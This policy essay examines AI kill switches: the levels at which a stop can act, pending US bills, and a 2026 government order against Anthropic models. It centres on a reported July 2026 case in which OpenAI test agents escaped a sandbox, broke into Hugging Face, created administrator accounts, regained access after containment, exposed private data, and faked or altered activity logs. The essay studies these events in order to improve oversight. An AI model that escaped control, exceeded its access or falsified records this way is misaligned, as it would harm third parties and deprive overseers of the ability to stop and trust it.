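Yue owned the computer and could reach it. Most companies rent their agents' models and run them on someone else's machines. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sort kill switches by the level at which they act. For a rented agent, the levels work out roughly like this:

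| Level | Narrow action | Broad action | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Disconnect one chip | Disable many chips at once | The data centre operator |
| Data centre | Cut power to one server | Cut power to the building | The cloud company |
| Network | Block one address | Disconnect many addresses | The company's network staff or an internet provider |
| Model access | Suspend one account | Withdraw the model from everyone | The developer or cloud company |
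| Agent software | End one session | Disable the program for all users | The user or the software's maker |

A narrow measure may miss part of the problem, while a broad one also affects uninvolved users or agents. If a company runs 1,000 agents on one account and one misbehaves, suspending the account also stops the other 999, but ending only that agent's session may leave its helper programs running. Feldgoise and colleagues think a narrow measure, such as an address filter, could block a person misusing a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broad measures at once, and the people who control them would have to coordinate.

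The people who notice the danger may also be unable to shut the system down. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* warns that a developer who spots a serious problem in another company's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. The AI Kill Switch Act would impose its duty on companies that operate or offer large models. It would have the most effect on access to models, and internet providers would not have to prepare anything.

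Some companies sell switches that act outside the agent. MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, has a product that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the agent's credentials, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). MuleSoft says the order holds "even if the agent tries to evade it". A buyer could test this claim, and the test should include an agent that has found another password, since blocking the credentials the company issued to the agent would leave that password working.

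A chip could also stop by default. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid licence. Such a chip would stop when its licence ran out, even if no stop signal reached it. But if the licence lasted a week, a chip barred from renewal at a random moment would keep running for three and a half days on average.

### The July 2026 break-in

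The best evidence on how long a real stop takes comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's technical report give the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
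| July 5 | A second alert; OpenAI takes the affected service offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 19 | A third alert; OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and begins wider containment |
| July 23 | Staff report that they have shut down all work involving the model family |
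| July 29 | Staff find and shut down another copy |

OpenAI received an alert two weeks before the break-in began. The alert that led to a lasting stop came eight days after the break-in started, and it took ten more days to find the last known copy, which was little used.

On June 27 the staff on call investigated, traced the activity to a test and decided to let it run, so a missing switch doesn't explain the first delay. Senator Josh Hawley has called the decision to keep testing reckless, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. The staff who made the decision may not have known how serious the signs were. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July 5 alert did not grasp the significance of behaviour that another team had seen in May. A law requiring a shutdown capability would not have put those leaders in touch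 with that team.

### From alert to pause

OpenAI has since changed how it responds to alerts. It uses monitors to check models' written reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If staff who receive one of the most severe alerts can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This rule makes stopping the default when nobody is sure, unlike at Knight Capital, where engineers kept searching for a fault while their servers traded.

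The two windows still add up to an hour, in which an agent that acts once a second could take 3,600 actions. On July 11, the agents shared secret data from Hugging Face with other agents only 26 minutes after first obtaining it.

An earlier alert would help more than a quicker pause. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, leaving plenty of time for both windows. The estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitors after it knew what to look for. Staff also have to respond to the alert, and in August OpenAI was still building a way to end tests automatically when they don't.

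Pausing whenever nobody can rule out danger makes sense for tests because an interrupted test costs little. Suppose a pause wastes $10,000 and would prevent a $10 million break-in if the alert is genuine. Pausing pays off if the chance that the alert is genuine exceeds

$10,000 ÷ $10 million = 0.001

or one in 1,000. If the pause instead took down a product that thousands of businesses rely on, and cost $5 million, the chance would have to exceed one in two. The same 30-minute rule could therefore do a lot of harm if a regulator simply copied it to deployed products.

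OpenAI eventually wants to remove people from this step. In a letter dated August 31 to House Democrats including Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, it said its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). The 30-minute rule comes from the company's own account of the incident, published five days before the letter, which also describes fully autonomous shutdown as an "end goal" for severe cases. Automation would remove the delay for checking, but every false alarm above the threshold would then trigger a shutdown.

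OpenAI did not give the lawmakers the logs they requested. Casar (2026) called the response insufficient and complained that outside investigators had only six days of supervised access and could not examine events after July 13. Outsiders can therefore do little to check how soon the new monitors would have raised an alert, or how thoroughly OpenAI stopped the agents afterwards.

### Reaching every copy

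Roughly 1,200 agents coordinated during the incident, according to Casar. A stop order that reached 99% of them would have left about 12 running. Staff need a complete list of what is running before they can stop all of it. In August, OpenAI was still developing a tool to find and halt tests across the company by type.

Other organisations may know even less about their agents. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the Stop Rogue AI Act, says agents are loose in networks where "nobody can see them or verify who built them". McEachran (2026) reports in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that the bill, introduced in September, would have the US standards agency NIST write standards and guidelines for controlling agents. An inventory matters because a kill switch can't stop an agent that nobody has listed without also stopping everything around it.

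Ending every agent's program would not have been enough in July either. OpenAI's staff also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. On July 19, agents running on a different model had regained administrator access with material that earlier agents left behind.

It is hard to confirm that every copy of an agent has been shut down. OpenAI's staff reported that the whole model family had been shut down on July 23, then found another copy six days later. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company in that position could have confirmed a shutdown in good faith and been wrong. According to Casar's letter, investigators also found agents faking records of their actions and trying to alter logs. Proof of a shutdown should therefore come from records that agents can't change, such as separately held measurements of network traffic and power use.

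### After the agents have stopped

Shutting down an agent doesn't retrieve data it has already sent. During the break-in, one agent copied some of Hugging Face's private data to a public page. Hugging Face could replace stolen passwords, and did replace some, but it couldn't undo the exposure of any data that strangers had read. Casar has asked OpenAI what happened to the data and credentials its models took.

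Restarting the tests also caused problems. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, two days after the second alert. It had closed the known route to administrator access but had not changed the agents' behaviour, and within about a day they had found another way onto the internet. After the July 20 containment, OpenAI began deciding for each test whether it could resume, under tighter isolation and monitoring. It also plans to specify who can approve a restart.

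The AI Kill Switch Act would cover some of these steps much better than others:

| Step | What the bill would provide |
|---|---|
| Detect the problem | A report within 15 days, once the company knows |
| Verify it | Consultation between officials before an order |
| Decide to stop | An official with the power to order it |
| Identify what to stop | The ability to suspend accounts that someone has already identified |
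| Cut it off | A duty to maintain the ability, without a prior test |
| Confirm the stop | Confirmation by the company, then a check by the government |
| Deal with actions already sent | Saved records, and notice to users where possible |
| Restart | A chance to ask for reconsideration within 48 hours |

The bill would give the government a new power to order a stop. If OpenAI had refused to act on July 20, the government could have forced it to, assuming the incident counted as a trigger. But OpenAI lost most of its time detecting the problem and deciding how serious it was, and the bill would do little to speed up either until someone told the government.

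### When the switch causes harm

The United States tried a broad stop on two Anthropic models in June 2026. According to an Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government phoned the company at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, citing a national security threat without further details. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the formal letter came at 5:21 p.m.

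Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to ask where an incident comes from, which effective measure would be least disruptive, who controls that measure, and how to verify that it worked. A company that doesn't know what the threat is can't help officials identify the least disruptive effective measure. The order also cut off everyone, although it targeted foreign nationals.

CEPA, a think tank, says the order came with no warning or transition period and hurt the models' users who defend computer networks, although it was meant to prevent cyberattacks. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among customers in the cybersecurity and tech industries. Neither source gives a figure for the damage, so it is hard to weigh against the harm the order may have prevented.

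The AI Kill Switch Act provides for graduated measures, from an "initial slow down to a full shutdown", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Slowing an agent from one action a second to one a minute would cut the actions it could take in OpenAI's hour from 3,600 to 60, and people could still use it for work that isn't urgent. But an agent that already has the password it needs can still do harm in 60 actions.

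The sponsors' other answer is backup systems. A backup would have helped Anthropic's customers in June if it had been good enough and could have served them all. If 1,000 hospitals lose the same model at once and their backup supplier can serve only 300, the other 700 have no backup. McEachran advises organisations to plan for a shutdown. They would also need to practise the plan, just as the developer needs to practise the shutdown.

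### Who should hold the switch

Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide when to order a stop. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that it remains dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. An official could use the power to punish a company or extract concessions from it.

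The June order shows why people worry about stop orders. Rozenshtein found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. When the government lifted the restrictions, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it had spent two weeks making sure the model had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). "Alignment" could mean a security fix or something much more political. An article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu reports that other governments have grown wary of Washington's control over models they use.

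The sponsors can reply that the June order needed no kill switch law, and that their bill would improve on it by listing triggers, requiring consultation and letting a company ask for reconsideration. I find this fairly persuasive as a comparison with the June order. But the triggers include an AI system's pursuit of an unintended goal, which officials could interpret very broadly, and an order would stay in force while the company objected. Misuse would be easier to detect if the evidence were published afterwards, as far as security allows, and if each order expired unless a court renewed it.

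An attacker with administrator access, which OpenAI's agents briefly had in part of the company's research systems, might be able to disable a shutdown control or use it against customers. A 2024 proposal for licensed chips warned that a badly built remote switch could become a target for cybercriminals, according to Slashdot. Companies could let one person stop a single agent but require two to withdraw a model from everyone. The second approval would delay a broad shutdown by a few minutes, which is usually acceptable because a mistaken shutdown does far more damage.

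Developers cannot stop downloaded copies of their open-weight models, and OpenAI expects open models to be about as capable as its July agents soon. A cloud company can still disconnect a copy on its servers, and an internet provider can block one running in an office, if they know where it is. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) therefore combines switches for chips and data centres with rules for deciding which data centres need monitoring.

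Frequent shutdowns could also push users towards models that are harder to stop. A letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) warns that companies and governments may adopt Chinese or other foreign models if they expect American ones to be cut off suddenly. If a fifth of a developer's customers moved their agents to downloaded models, the developer's switch could no longer stop those agents, even if it worked well in drills.
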